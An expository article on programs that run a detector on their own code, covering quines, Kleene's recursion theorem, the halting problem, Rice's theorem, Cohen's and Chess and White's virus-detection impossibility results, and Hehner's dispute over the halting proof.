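# Can a program run a detector on its own code and act on the verdict?

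## What does it mean for a program to run a detector on itself?

A detector is a program that takes the code of any program and answers yes or no to one fixed question about what that program will do, such as whether it will ever stop running. The answer is called the verdict. A program can run a detector on itself by giving it a copy of its own code, then use the verdict to choose its next step. Detectors are one kind of predictor, which is anything, human or machine, that states in advance what an agent will do.

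The idea of a program running a detector on itself is older than the electronic computer. In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) imagined a machine that tests the descriptions of machines one by one and eventually reaches its own. He used it to prove that no mechanical test can determine, for every machine, whether it will go on printing digits forever. In the 1960s philosophers began to argue about a human counterpart, in which a person hears a prediction of her own choice and is free to act against it. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose, met a similar case in problems where an agent can work out what someone has predicted it will choose.

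### Programs as text

A program is a list of instructions, which can be very simple. David Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* uses only three: add one to a number in memory, subtract one from it, and jump to another line if the number is zero. To add two numbers, a program repeatedly subtracts one from the second and adds one to the first until the second is zero. Multiplication is repeated addition, and longer lists of the same three instructions can do whatever any other computer does.

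A program is text, so another program can take it as data, just as a spelling checker takes a document. Turing wrote out the rules of each of his machines in seven characters (six letters and the semicolon), then replaced each character with a digit. The rules of a machine that alternately prints 0 and 1 forever become a 47-digit number beginning 3133253117. He then designed a universal machine that reads such a description and carries out its rules, printing whatever the original machine would have printed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that the program and the record of what it has done so far lie side by side on one tape, and that the universal machine treats both as strings of letters it can copy, mark, compare and erase.

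A program can therefore examine another program's text without running it, or it can simulate the other program by running the text, or a copy of it, step by step to see what happens.

### Programs that never stop

A program whose jumps all lead forward must reach its last line, but a backward jump can keep it running forever. Evans's shortest example is a single line that amounts to "if memory location 0 holds zero, go to line 1". The location starts at zero and nothing changes it, so the line repeats endlessly. Computer scientists say that a program halts when it stops, and the halting problem is the task of telling, for any program, whether it halts.

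Simulating a program can show that it halts, but cannot always show that it doesn't. A program still running after a million steps may run for ever or may stop at step 1,000,001, and any higher limit leaves the same uncertainty. A simulator could also check for repeated states. If a program returns to exactly the same state, with the same memory contents and the same current instruction, it will repeat what it did before and never halt. But some programs run for ever without repeating a state, such as a machine that writes a 0, moves one square along an endless tape, and does the same there.

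Real computers have finite memory, so in principle they must either halt or repeat a state. This is of little use because the number of possible states is so large. A computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, Evans's example of a very small one, has 2^131,072 possible memory states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81).

Short programs can also run for a very long time before they halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows this for Turing machines, the simple devices of the 1936 paper, whose "states" play roughly the part of numbered lines in a program. Among machines with five states and two symbols, the slowest to halt takes 47,176,870 steps from a blank tape, which a modern computer simulates easily. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes too many steps for anyone to simulate to the end.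 The number exceeds a tower of powers of two whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos.

Whether a program halts can also depend on unsolved problems in mathematics. The same paper describes a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and halts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, which would disprove Goldbach's conjecture of 1742. A 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of the primes, is false.

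### What a detector can promise

Suppose an office wants a checker that reports whether any given program will ever delete a file. Wood (2015) lists similar everyday questions, such as whether a program will ever send sensitive information over the network or run out of memory. These questions are about what a program does, and searching its text does not settle them. For example, a delete command may be on a line that the program never reaches, or reaches only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

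The checker could simulate the program and answer "yes" as soon as the program deletes a file. If a harmless program never halts, the checker never halts either. This makes it a partial detector, meaning that it gives no answer for some programs. A total detector always stops with an answer for every program. The checker becomes total if it answers "no" after a million steps without a deletion, but it is then wrong about any program that deletes its first file later than that.

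A question about programs is decidable if some total detector answers it correctly for every program. Whether a program's text contains the word "delete" is decidable. So is whether a program halts within a million steps, since a simulator can run the program and count its steps. Whether a program ever halts is undecidable. The proof is a diagonal argument, which refutes any supposed universal detector by building a program that does the opposite of the detector's verdict.

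Detecting whether a program deletes a file is no easier than detecting whether it halts, as an argument Evans makes about computer viruses shows. From any program P, we can build a new program that runs P with its file operations redirected to a scratch copy of the disk, so that P can't delete any real files, and then deletes a real file. The new program deletes a real file exactly when P halts. We could therefore use an infallible deletion checker to decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

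This result is about one detector for all programs. For any single program, a correct detector trivially exists, because either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no is right about it, even if nobody knows which. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer points out in *Soundness and Completeness* that undecidability excludes only a general termination checker, and that existing analysers give reliable answers for very large classes of programs.

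Such answers are reliable if the detector is sound, meaning that it never gives a false answer, though it may leave questions open. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes sound detectors that answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. A detector like this can reach its answer without running the program to the end. The simplest is the repetition-watcher, which simulates a machine (in practice for up to 1,000 steps) and stores every state of machine and tape. If one recurs, the machine provably never halts. A second detector catches machines that repeat a pattern while shifting it along the tape, which the first would miss. Another starts from the halting instruction and works out what the machine must have been doing one step earlier, then one step before that, until it reaches a contradiction. For one machine whose first 10,000 steps look extremely complex,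 three backward steps are enough to show that it cannot halt later on.

Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues report that partial detectors of this sort settled all but 13 of the 181,385,789 machines in the fifth Busy Beaver proof, and that people wrote individual proofs for those 13. One of the 13 enters its endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Some slightly larger machines remain unsettled. bbchallenge's *BB(2,5)*, a page kept by the online collaboration behind these proofs, lists 37 machines with two states and five symbols that remained unsettled on 3 November 2026, after AI-assisted proofs had settled 22 others. On 30 October, bbchallenge counted 1,303 unsettled machines with six states and two symbols.

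Soundness needs more care when a detector must always give one of two answers. Floyd (1989), in an unpublished draft, considers a total halting detector whose "true" guarantees that the program halts and whose "false" guarantees nothing. It is sound if one reads "false" as "not established". Programmers use "sound" in conflicting ways because they differ on how to read the two answers. Meyer calls an analysis sound if it misses no error. Under the coding guidelines of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University, a tool is sound if it raises no false alarms. Every "no" from the deletion checker is trustworthy if the checker is sound in Meyer's sense, and every "yes" is trustworthy if it is sound in the SEI's sense. Both usages fit the definition above once it is clear which answer counts as an assertion. Meyer says that the choice depends on what the analyser is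 meant to establish.

### The four-line program

With these terms the whole situation fits into four lines:

```
1.  mine    :=  the code of this program
2.  run Detector on mine until it stops
3.  verdict :=  the answer Detector gave, yes or no
4.  if verdict = yes, do A; otherwise do B
```

"This program" means all four lines, together with the code of the detector that line 2 runs. The detector examines the whole program, of which it is only one part. One can also give a detector only its own code, which is a simpler case. A perfect halting detector, if one existed, would stop on every input, so its verdict on its own code would be "halts", and Evans notes that there is no contradiction in this. Complications start when the program does something else after the verdict.

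Programs very like this one appear throughout the literature. Strachey (1965), in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, gives a routine of a couple of lines that applies a halting detector to itself and loops if the answer is "halts". He was reconstructing a proof that Turing had given him in 1953. Floyd's program makes a copy of itself, runs the detector on the copy and acts on the result. Finlayson (2025), in *The Recursion Theorem*, writes almost the same steps for students. All three programs do the opposite of the verdict in order to produce a contradiction, whereas line 4 of this program also allows other responses to the verdict.

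Let the detector be the deletion checker, and let the program have two possible actions, to delete a certain file or to keep it. These are its options:

| Reaction | After the verdict "it will delete a file" | After the verdict "it will not" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | delete | delete |
| Ignore | keep | keep |
| Obey | delete | keep |
| Defy | keep | delete |
| Respond by chance | toss a coin | toss a coin |

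Two verdicts and two actions allow exactly four fixed rules, which are listed in the first four rows. A program that follows the defying rule is called a defiant program, or "contrapredictive" or "counterpredictive" in philosophy. The verbs come from human conduct, but here they describe only line 4 of the program and don't imply a motive.

The last row needs a source of randomness. An ordinary program lacks one because its present state determines its next step. Turing allowed for machines that stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to choose, and a random device can take the operator's place. A program can also mix rules, such as by keeping the file after one verdict and tossing a coin after the other.

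### Three questions in one

The statement that a program cannot predict itself, which people sometimes use to sum up this subject, conflates at least three claims. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The four-line program may be impossible to build. Line 1 seems to require a text that contains a complete copy of itself, which would need a copy inside the copy, and so on without end. The recursion theorem addresses this problem, since it shows that any program can be rewritten to have its own code available as data. The program could also get stuck on line 2, if the detector never stops.

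It may instead mean that the verdict must be wrong. A program can run all four lines to completion and still receive a false answer. For example, a detector that answers "no" to everything is easy to build and halts immediately. Whether its "no" is true of the program that runs it depends on what line 4 says. For a more serious detector, it also depends on how the detector reaches its answers.

The sentence may also mean that the agent gains nothing by running the detector, which doesn't depend simply on whether the verdict is true. A program that ignores its verdict does the same thing whether the verdict is true or false, and has used computing time to get it. Even a false verdict might do some good. For example, a program that receives a mistaken "it will delete a file" could make a backup that turns out to be useful for some other reason. Whether knowing the verdict helps depends on the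 agent's goals, what else it could have done with the time, and whether anyone else is acting on the same prediction.

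## How can a program get hold of its own code?

The four-line program can't contain a complete written-out copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. But line 1 only has to get the code into memory by the time line 2 runs, so the program can contain a shorter text and compute the full code from it.

### A program that prints itself

A program that prints its own code is known as a quine. According to Esolang's *Quine*, Douglas Hofstadter chose the name in 1979, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. There are English sentences that work the same way:

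> Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same line again. The words outside the quotation marks are an instruction that applies to the same words inside them.

To turn this into a program, we need a template, which is a text with a blank in it, and an operation that fills the blank. Let `fill(t)` mean the text t with its first blank replaced by t itself in quotation marks. The template is 24 characters long:

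```
t := ___ ; print fill(t)
```

Filling the blank with the template's own quotation gives the whole program, which has 47 characters:

```
t := "t := ___ ; print fill(t)" ; print fill(t)
```

The program's first instruction stores the quoted template under the name t. Its second instruction fills the blank in t with a quoted copy of t and prints the result. We made the program from the template by the same operation, so the output matches the program character for character.

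The nesting stops after one level because the quoted template has a blank where the program has a quotation. The full text exists only after `fill` assembles it in memory, and that text also contains a single quotation with a blank in it. The same string serves "first as program, and second as data", as Hofstadter puts it (quoted on Esolang).

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a working example in the Python language. Slightly shortened, it reads:

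```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

Here `%r` is the blank, the single `%` fills it, and the doubled `%%` in the template comes out as a single one.

*The Recursion Theorem* presents the same design in the form of a Turing machine with two parts, A and B. Part A prints the description of B. Part B then reads that output, computes the description of the machine that must have printed it, and puts this description in front of the output. B can't simply be defined as the part that prints A's description, because A is already defined in terms of B and the definitions would be circular.

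A quine can do more than print itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) shows a self-reproducing C program that stores its main text as a list of character codes. It prints the list as numbers, then prints it again as text. Thompson notes that such a program can contain any amount of "excess baggage", which it reproduces along with the rest. In his example the baggage is a comment, but it could be a detector.

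In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a similar design for physical machines that build copies of themselves. It had seemed that a machine could only build machines simpler than itself, because it would have to contain both a full description of its product and the means of building it. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, von Neumann's automaton has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself. The controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint, has the constructor build a new machine from one, and attaches the other to the new machine. The blueprint is therefore used in the same two ways as the quoted template, as instructions to follow and as text to copy. If it also describes an extra device, the new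 machine will have that device too.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The American logician Stephen Kleene had already proved a much more general result, now called the second recursion theorem, in 1938. It is called the second because Kleene also proved another recursion theorem, about definitions that refer to themselves. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, notes that Kleene stated and proved the second theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short paper, without announcing it.

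Let f be any computable function that turns the code of one program into the code of another and always stops with an answer. For example, f might add an instruction to the end of whatever program it receives. The theorem can then be stated as follows:

**For every computable f there is a program e that behaves like the program f(e).**

"Behaves like" means that on every input the two programs give the same output, or both run for ever. Their texts may be quite different. The proof has three steps:

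1. For any program x, let d(x) be the program "On input w, run x on the code of x. If this stops, treat the output as a program and run it on w." To write d(x), one only has to insert the code of x into a fixed text, so d is computable.
2. Some program v therefore takes any x and computes f(d(x)). It writes out d(x), without running it, and applies f to the result. It always stops, because f does.
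3. Let e be d(v). By the definition of d, e runs v on the code of v. The output is f(d(v)), which is f(e). Then e runs f(e) on w, so e behaves like f(e).

Running v on its own code corresponds to filling a template with its own quotation. If f(x) is a program that prints x, then e behaves like f(e) and prints its own code, which makes it a quine.

This version of the theorem is due to Hartley Rogers, whose 1967 textbook made it well known. It is often called Rogers's fixed-point theorem because f leaves the behaviour of e unchanged. In Kleene's own version, for any program A with two inputs there is a program R that, on input w, behaves like A on the inputs R and w. R therefore carries out A's task with its own code supplied as an input. Fenner (2024) shows in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that each version implies the other. To get Kleene's from Rogers's, let f(r) be the program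 "on input w, run A on r and w". To get Rogers's from Kleene's, let A be the program that, on inputs r and w, computes f(r) and runs the result on w.

Kleene's proof needs only an operation that fixes one input of a two-input program. A programmer can do this by adding a line at the top that sets the input to a quoted value. *On Abstract Computer Virology from a Recursion-theoretic Perspective* (Bonfante, Kaczmarek and Marion, 2006) explains that applying this operation to a program and its own text gives a program with its own code stored inside. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) carries out the construction in a tiny language with no loops or tests, only assignments and a few operations for taking lists apart and joining them. A program can therefore rebuild its own code even in a language far too weak for general computing.

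### Adding the detector

Let D be the code of any detector. To get the four-line program from the theorem, let f(x) be that program with D as its detector and its first line changed to `mine := "x"`, where the code of x is written out between the quotation marks.

Computing f(x) only requires inserting text, so f always stops. By the theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), so e runs D on its own code and acts on the verdict. The text of f(e) is different from that of e, and a detector that judges programs by their wording could give a different verdict on it.

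The template method gives the same result more directly:

```
t := "t := ___ ; mine := fill(t) ; REST" ; mine := fill(t) ; REST
```

REST stands for lines 2 to 4 with all of D's code, and appears in full in both places. D's code may contain quotation marks, so `fill` must mark them to show that they don't end the quotation. Python's `%r` does this automatically.

The construction works whether or not D is accurate, and even if D never stops. If D runs for ever on the code of e, then e stays on line 2 for ever, just as f(e) does, and the theorem still holds. The four-line program can therefore be built for every detector whose code is available, so any difficulty must arise when the program runs.

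### What it costs

In the template method, D's code appears once as instructions and once inside the quotation, so the program is about twice as long as D. Jones finds the same duplication in Kleene's construction, although a computer can keep one copy in memory and refer to it from both places. The printed program may then be much longer than the stored version.

A program can avoid the second copy by storing D's code only as quoted text and using an interpreter to execute it. The program e in the three-step proof does this. Its length is about the length of D plus a constant, which covers the interpreter, the copying instructions and the rest of the four lines. If D is a million characters long, this program is a little over a million characters, compared with a little over two million for the template method.

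The running time is the time needed to rebuild the code plus the time D takes to check it. Jones found that rebuilding took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps for a small program, in a language where programs read strings one character at a time. He used a construction by Lawrence Moss that is similar to Kleene's but ran about twice as fast. In a language where a program can refer to a stored text without reading through it, rebuilding takes a fixed number of steps however long the program is. A modern processor would need far less than a second for 40,000 simple steps, although Jones calls the set-up expensive. For any serious detector, running D takes nearly all the time.

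A program can take much longer to run if it runs its own code instead of just handing it to a detector. Jones describes a 1989 experiment he took part in, which used a program that computes factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). To find the factorial of n, the program ran its own code on n − 1 and multiplied the answer by n. Each call added an interpreter running inside the previous one, so the running time grew exponentially with n. The researchers had expected it to grow in proportion to n. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) lists avoiding this buildup of interpreter layers as a problem on which there has been only some recent progress. The four-line program adds no such layers unless D works by running the code it examines.

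### Easier ways to get the code

A program can open the file that contains it. People who write quines regard this as cheating, and *Quine Programs* says that a quine may not "step outside itself" like this. *Quines* mentions other easy solutions, such as a built-in instruction that prints the program, or an empty program, which prints nothing and so prints itself. Rules against such shortcuts keep the puzzle interesting, but they don't matter to someone who only wants to run a detector. Reading the file works well if it is the right file. If somebody has edited it since the program started, the detector may examine a different program, and if the computer has only a compiled version, the detector may have nothing to examine.

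The system that runs the program can also supply the code. An interpreter needs a program's text to execute it, so the 1989 researchers added a special symbol to their language whose value is always the text of the running program. They also let programs call the running interpreter directly, instead of starting another inside it. The factorial program then took time proportional to n, but every program had to run through an interpreter. A user could instead type in the code as input, but the program would then examine whatever the user typed, even if it wasn't the program's own code.

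On paper, the shortest way is to use the program's name. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) writes a program called `contradictory-virus` that contains the test `D(contradictory-virus)`, where the name stands for the program's whole text. Ordinary programming languages don't generally treat names this way, but the recursion theorem justifies the shorthand by showing that a programmer can always replace the name with instructions that rebuild the text. Fenner says that one can write an algorithm as though its own description were already on the machine's tape, although the machine actually computes that description in the first part of its run.

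Turing's machine of 1936 needed none of these methods. It tests every machine description in turn, so it reaches its own without having to recognise it.

### Having the code without understanding it

Fenner's remark that the theorem allows machines to be "self-aware" is true only in the sense that a program can have its own text as data. Jones gives the example of a program that rebuilds its code, doesn't use it, and returns its input unchanged. Another program prints 1 if its input is its own code and 0 otherwise. It only needs to compare two strings character by character, so it works whether or not anyone knows what the rest of the code does.

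Some facts about a program's behaviour cannot be determined even when its text is available. Fenner proves that no total detector can always tell correctly whether a program is the shortest one that does what it does. Suppose such a detector existed. A program R could rebuild its own code, measure its length, and go through all programs in turn until the detector approved one longer than R. It would find one eventually, because there are infinitely many different behaviours and each has a shortest program. R would then run that program and so behave exactly like it. But R is shorter, so the detector was wrong to approve the longer program.

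A program can't always find out what it will do by running its own code. One of Fenner's exercises is about a machine whose only instruction is to run itself on its input. The recursion theorem guarantees that such a machine exists, but implies only that it behaves like itself, which is true of every machine. The standard construction produces a machine that never stops, because each time it runs its code, that code rebuilds itself and runs again.

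A time limit prevents this. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to obtain a program that simulates itself for at most T steps, where T is a number chosen in advance. The theorem would apply even without the limit, contrary to what they say, because the function f only has to write a program that simulates x, whether or not that program would ever stop. The limit lets the simulation finish, but it also means that the simulation covers only the beginning of the program's own run. A step-by-step simulation of T steps takes at least T steps, and rebuilding the code takes some more, so the simulation never reaches what the program does after the simulation ends.

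## What happens when the program does the opposite of the verdict?

Suppose line 4 of the four-line program reads "if verdict = yes, keep the file; otherwise delete it". The detector is the checker that answers whether a program will ever delete a file, and we assume for now that the checker deletes nothing itself. The program is then defiant, and its run can go in three ways:

| The checker | The program | True answer | Result |
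|---|---|---|---|
| answers "it will delete a file" | keeps the file | no | the checker is wrong |
| answers "it will not" | deletes the file | yes | the checker is wrong |
| never answers | stays on line 2 for ever | no | the checker is silent |

The checker's code always determines in advance what the program will do. If the checker always returns "no", the program deletes the file. If the checker searches the program's text for a delete command, it finds the one in line 4 and returns "yes", so the program keeps the file.

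Some checkers can also answer UNKNOWN. Line 4 treats every answer except "yes" the same way, so the program deletes the file after an UNKNOWN. That answer isn't false, but it leaves open whether the program will delete the file.

### When no verdict comes

A checker that works only by simulation never gives a verdict on this program. It runs the program's code, which rebuilds the code and starts another copy of the checker. That copy runs the code again, and so on. The program never reaches line 4, so the file is safe and the true answer is "no".

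An observer who notices this can correctly answer "no", but the checker can't, because the program would then go on to line 4 and delete the file. The observer could be a program. For example, we can add an exception to the checker so that it answers "no" whenever its input is exactly the text of this defiant program. The new checker is right, because the program still contains the old checker and is still stuck. But the new checker gives a wrong answer, or none, for the defiant program that contains it.

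Stoddart (2019), in *The Halting Paradox*, gives an example with three programs. Skip stops at once, Loop runs for ever, and S applies a halting test to itself, then loops if the answer is "halts" and stops otherwise. Stoddart's test checks where in memory the call came from. If the call came from outside S, the test correctly answers that S does not halt. If it came from inside S, the test gives no answer and stops everything with an error message, which Stoddart counts as a form of not halting.

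A sound checker whose only possible verdicts are "yes" and "no" can't return a verdict on a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite, because either verdict would be false. Anyone who knows the checker is sound can therefore work out, without running anything, that the program will never delete the file.

### The halting problem

The undecidability of halting follows directly. Suppose that a detector always returns a correct answer about whether a given program halts. Then we can write a program that runs this detector on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and stops if the answer is "does not halt". Either answer is wrong, so no such detector exists.

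Textbooks usually avoid the recursion theorem by letting the user supply the code. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) describes a version in which a program q takes any program p as input and runs the detector to find out whether p halts when given its own text. Then q does the opposite of what the detector predicts for p. The detector can't be correct, because if it were, q would halt on its own text exactly if it didn't halt.

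People usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur there and that Turing designed his machines to run forever. They found the familiar argument in a 1952 book by Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Turing's main result was that no program can decide whether a machine prints infinitely many digits. This question is strictly harder than the halting problem, so proving it undecidable is a weaker result.

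Turing's own machine has no instruction to do the opposite of the verdict, yet it makes either verdict about itself false. It tests machine descriptions one by one, and for each machine that the detector approves as printing for ever, it works out one digit of that machine's output and copies it. At some point it reaches its own description. If the detector rejects it, the machine moves on to the next description and keeps printing for ever, so the rejection was wrong. If the detector approves it, the machine must find its own next digit by running itself until that digit appears. The digit never appears, because the machine can print it only after finding it, so the approval was wrong too. Hamkins and Nenu say that Turing's paper contains nothing like the modern self-referential proof, but this refutation of both verdicts comes close.

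Turing then showed that no detector can tell whether a machine will ever print a particular symbol, such as 0. Suppose such a detector existed. For any program p, let p₁ be a version of p that prints another symbol in place of its first 0, let p₂ do the same for the first two 0s, and so on. A program q runs the detector on each of these in turn and prints a 0 only if it finds one that never prints 0. Then q never prints a 0 exactly when p prints infinitely many, so running the detector on q would show whether p prints infinitely many 0s. The same test works for 1s. A machine that prints infinitely many binary digits must print infinitely many 0s or infinitely many 1s, so the detector could be used to tell whether a machine does this, which Turing had just proved undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu regard the printing problem as almost identical to the halting problem, because any program can be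 made to print a special symbol just before it stops.

### Viruses

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, calls a program a virus if it can insert copies of itself, exact or altered, into other programs. His 1984 proof that no detector can recognise every virus uses a program called `contradictory-virus`. The program infects another file if detector D classifies `contradictory-virus` as not a virus, and otherwise infects nothing, so D is wrong either way.

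*Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* (Selçuk, Orhan and Batur) mentions a small flaw in Cohen's argument that Franz Steinparz noticed in 1991. If D is a virus, `contradictory-virus` infects files just by running D, so D can correctly classify `contradictory-virus` as a virus. Cohen's argument therefore covers only detectors that are not viruses, just as the table above assumes a checker that deletes nothing. The paper also says that Cohen gave a more formal proof in 1989, by showing that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. Such a proof can avoid the flaw Steinparz noticed, because the programs it constructs need not contain the detector.

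Cohen's second theorem is about viruses that change their own text as they spread. Someone defending a computer might want a detector, D, that determines whether two different-looking variants are equivalent, meaning that they do the same thing. Cohen describes a virus with two variants, P1 and P2, that differ in one instruction. Both run D on the pair. If D returns "equivalent", P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they are not equivalent. If D returns "different", neither prints anything, so they are equivalent. If D never returns an answer, both get stuck at the same point, so they are equivalent but D can't report it. Each variant needs both texts to run D, and it can produce the other's by changing a single digit in its own.

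### Rice's theorem

None of these proofs depends on anything special about halting, deleting or infecting. The computer scientist Eric Hehner shows this in *Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013) with an invented verb, "calumate", which he never defines. The usual proof still works as long as one program calumates and another does not.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, had already proved a general result, which we can state in terms of detectors:

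**If a question about behaviour has the answer "yes" for some programs and "no" for others, no total detector answers it correctly for every program.**

A question is about behaviour if its true answer is the same for any two programs that behave alike in the recursion theorem's sense. To prove the theorem, we take a program *a* for which the true answer is "yes" and a program *b* for which it is "no". We then build a program that runs the detector on its own code and behaves like *b* if the verdict is "yes" and like *a* if it is "no", so the verdict is false in both cases.

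The theorem covers whether a program halts on a given input, whether it ever outputs the number 7, and whether it correctly computes factorials. It also covers file deletion and infection if we count changes to files as part of a program's behaviour. It does not cover questions about a program's speed or about its text, such as its length. Whether a program halts within a million steps is decidable, and two programs that behave alike can differ on it because one is slower. Some questions outside the theorem are also undecidable, such as Fenner's question of whether a program is the shortest that does what it does. The theorem doesn't cover that question because a longer program can behave in exactly the same way.

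*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) proves the theorem without using a program that does the opposite of the verdict. The proof starts from Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a whole-number solution. No such method exists. For any equation, Brossard builds two programs that search for a solution by trying every possibility. If they find one, the first program then behaves like *a* and the second like *b*. If there is no solution, both search forever, so they behave alike. A correct detector would give the two programs different verdicts exactly when the equation had a solution, so it would solve Hilbert's problem, which is impossible.

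Brossard checked his proof with Rocq, a program that verifies every step. The proof still relies on self-reference indirectly, because the one he uses for Hilbert's tenth problem starts from the undecidability of halting.

### One program for each detector

These theorems show that every detector has some program that it gets wrong or never answers. But no single program makes every detector fail, because each program has a detector that judges it correctly, even if that detector gives the same answer for every program.

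A program that does the opposite of the verdict is built to contradict only the detector it contains. If that detector always returns a verdict, another detector can easily predict the program by running the first detector on it and reversing the verdict.

Every total halting detector is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, we could add the correct answers as exceptions and get a perfect detector, which can't exist.

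Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, and that for any particular scheme, some virus can get past it. His example virus begins with the line 1234567. A detector can look for that line, but an attacker can then change it to 123456. He concluded that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected".

This conclusion is too strong for viruses that change their own code. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) describes a single virus that no algorithm can detect without error. The paper defines a virus as a set of programs in which each program produces every other, directly or through a chain of copies, and to which no further program could be added. The simplest virus is a single program that produces itself. To detect a virus, an algorithm must stop on every program and answer "yes" exactly when the program belongs to the set.

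Their virus W contains a subroutine, a section of code that the rest of the program can call. Each copy first runs this subroutine on the copy's own text. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy stops. Otherwise, it produces a new copy in which a randomly generated program replaces the subroutine. In the simplest copy, the subroutine always returns "false", so that copy always spreads.

Let C be any proposed detector for W. Random generation will sometimes produce C, so some copy has C as its subroutine. If C returns "true" for that copy, the copy stops without producing anything, so it is not a virus and the result is a false positive. If C returns "false", the copy spreads and can later produce the simplest copy again, so it belongs to W and the result is a false negative.

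This does not conflict with the fact that each individual program has a correct detector, because W is an infinite set. For every detector, W includes either a defiant program that the detector misses or a close relative of one that triggers a false alarm. The full claim is that there is a single virus for which every detector gets some program wrong. The halting problem has the same form, since it is a single question that no detector answers correctly for every program. Chess and White's contribution is to show that the programs that detectors get wrong can all be descendants of one another.

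Chess and White also prove a stronger version, in which a detector for W may give any answer about programs infected with other viruses. The proof still works, because the copy that contains C either belongs to W or is not infected at all. An appendix removes the need for randomness by having the virus count through all possible subroutines. Chess and White say that the result has little immediate effect on practical scanners, since users don't mind false alarms about strange programs that nobody has on their computer.

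### Is the halting question inconsistent?

Hehner agrees that nobody can write a perfect halting detector, but he disputes the reason. In *Epimenides, Gödel, Turing* (2016), he calls the halting problem "just the Liar's Paradox in fancy clothing". The liar's paradox is the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. He thinks the specification of a halting detector contradicts itself in a similar way, so our inability to write one is not evidence of a limit on computing.

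Hehner's main argument does not assume that halting is computable. It uses the halting function h, which assigns yes to every program that halts and no to every program that doesn't, whether or not any program can calculate it. He then defines a text d as "if h(d) is yes, loop for ever; otherwise stop". If h(d) is yes, d loops, so h(d) should be no; if h(d) is no, d stops, so h(d) should be yes. Hehner concludes that the contradiction comes from h itself. He gets the same result by adding to the programming language an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the values of h without calculating them.

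He compares this with Bertrand Russell's barber, who shaves exactly the men in town who don't shave themselves. The barber can neither shave himself nor leave himself unshaved, so no such barber exists, but nobody concludes from this that shaving is incomputable.

Stoddart defends Hehner using his three programs, Skip, Loop and S. A table of correct answers would list Skip as halting and Loop as not halting, but either entry for S would be wrong. He concludes that neither S nor the halting test exists, even as a concept.

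Huizing, Kuiper and Verhoeff (2010), in *Halting Still Standing*, reply that Hehner tacitly assumes that his equation for d has a solution. Some equations have none. No number equals itself plus one, for example, but that doesn't make addition inconsistent. If no program computes h, then "if h(d) is yes" is not a program instruction, and h does not have to assign an answer to d. Huizing and colleagues say that this problem does not affect the usual proof about programs. Once the detector is a program, the quine method writes out the defiant program in full, so the defiant program certainly exists. We can then only give up the assumption that the detector is always right.

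The same point answers one of Hehner's parodies of the proof. He defines a number D as 1 if D is even and 0 otherwise, and says that by the usual reasoning evenness would be incomputable. But no number fits this definition, so it doesn't give us a number that an evenness test would get wrong. In contrast, we can write and run a program that does the opposite of the verdict.

It also answers Stoddart. Suppose the test inside S is any program that always gives an answer. If it answers that S halts, S loops, and the correct table entry for S is "does not halt". If it answers that S doesn't halt, S halts, and the correct entry is "halts". We can complete the table in both cases, but the completed table disagrees with the test about S, which is what it means for the test to fail to compute halting.

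Hehner's oracle argument goes wrong because adding an oracle creates a new language with more programs. He requires the oracle to answer for every program in the new language, including programs that use the oracle to do the opposite of its answer. No such oracle can exist, but the halting function for the old language is still consistent, and so is an oracle that computes it.

Hehner gives a proof that avoids most of his objections. He takes any program P that answers yes or no about texts, without assuming that P detects halting, and builds a program that does the opposite of what P answers. He finds that P differs from the halting function in every case, including the one in which P never stops. He rejects the conclusion only because P might be an oracle, but an oracle is not an ordinary program.

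Part of the disagreement has been about what Hehner is objecting to. Shallit (2013), in *Eric Hehner Replies*, said that Hehner had to point to the exact line of the standard proof that was wrong, but had criticised his own version instead. Hehner replied that his paper had identified the faulty lines. His *History of my Problems with the Halting Problem* (2013) quotes a conference referee who said that replacing "terminate" with an undefined word does not damage the argument, as Rice's theorem shows. The referee was right, since the calumation proof is a special case of Rice's theorem.

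Hehner later changed his position. In *Diagonalize Then Reduce* (2016), he accepts that the halting function for programs in a language L is consistent and does not refer to itself. He argues that no program in L can compute it, but that a program in another language M might.

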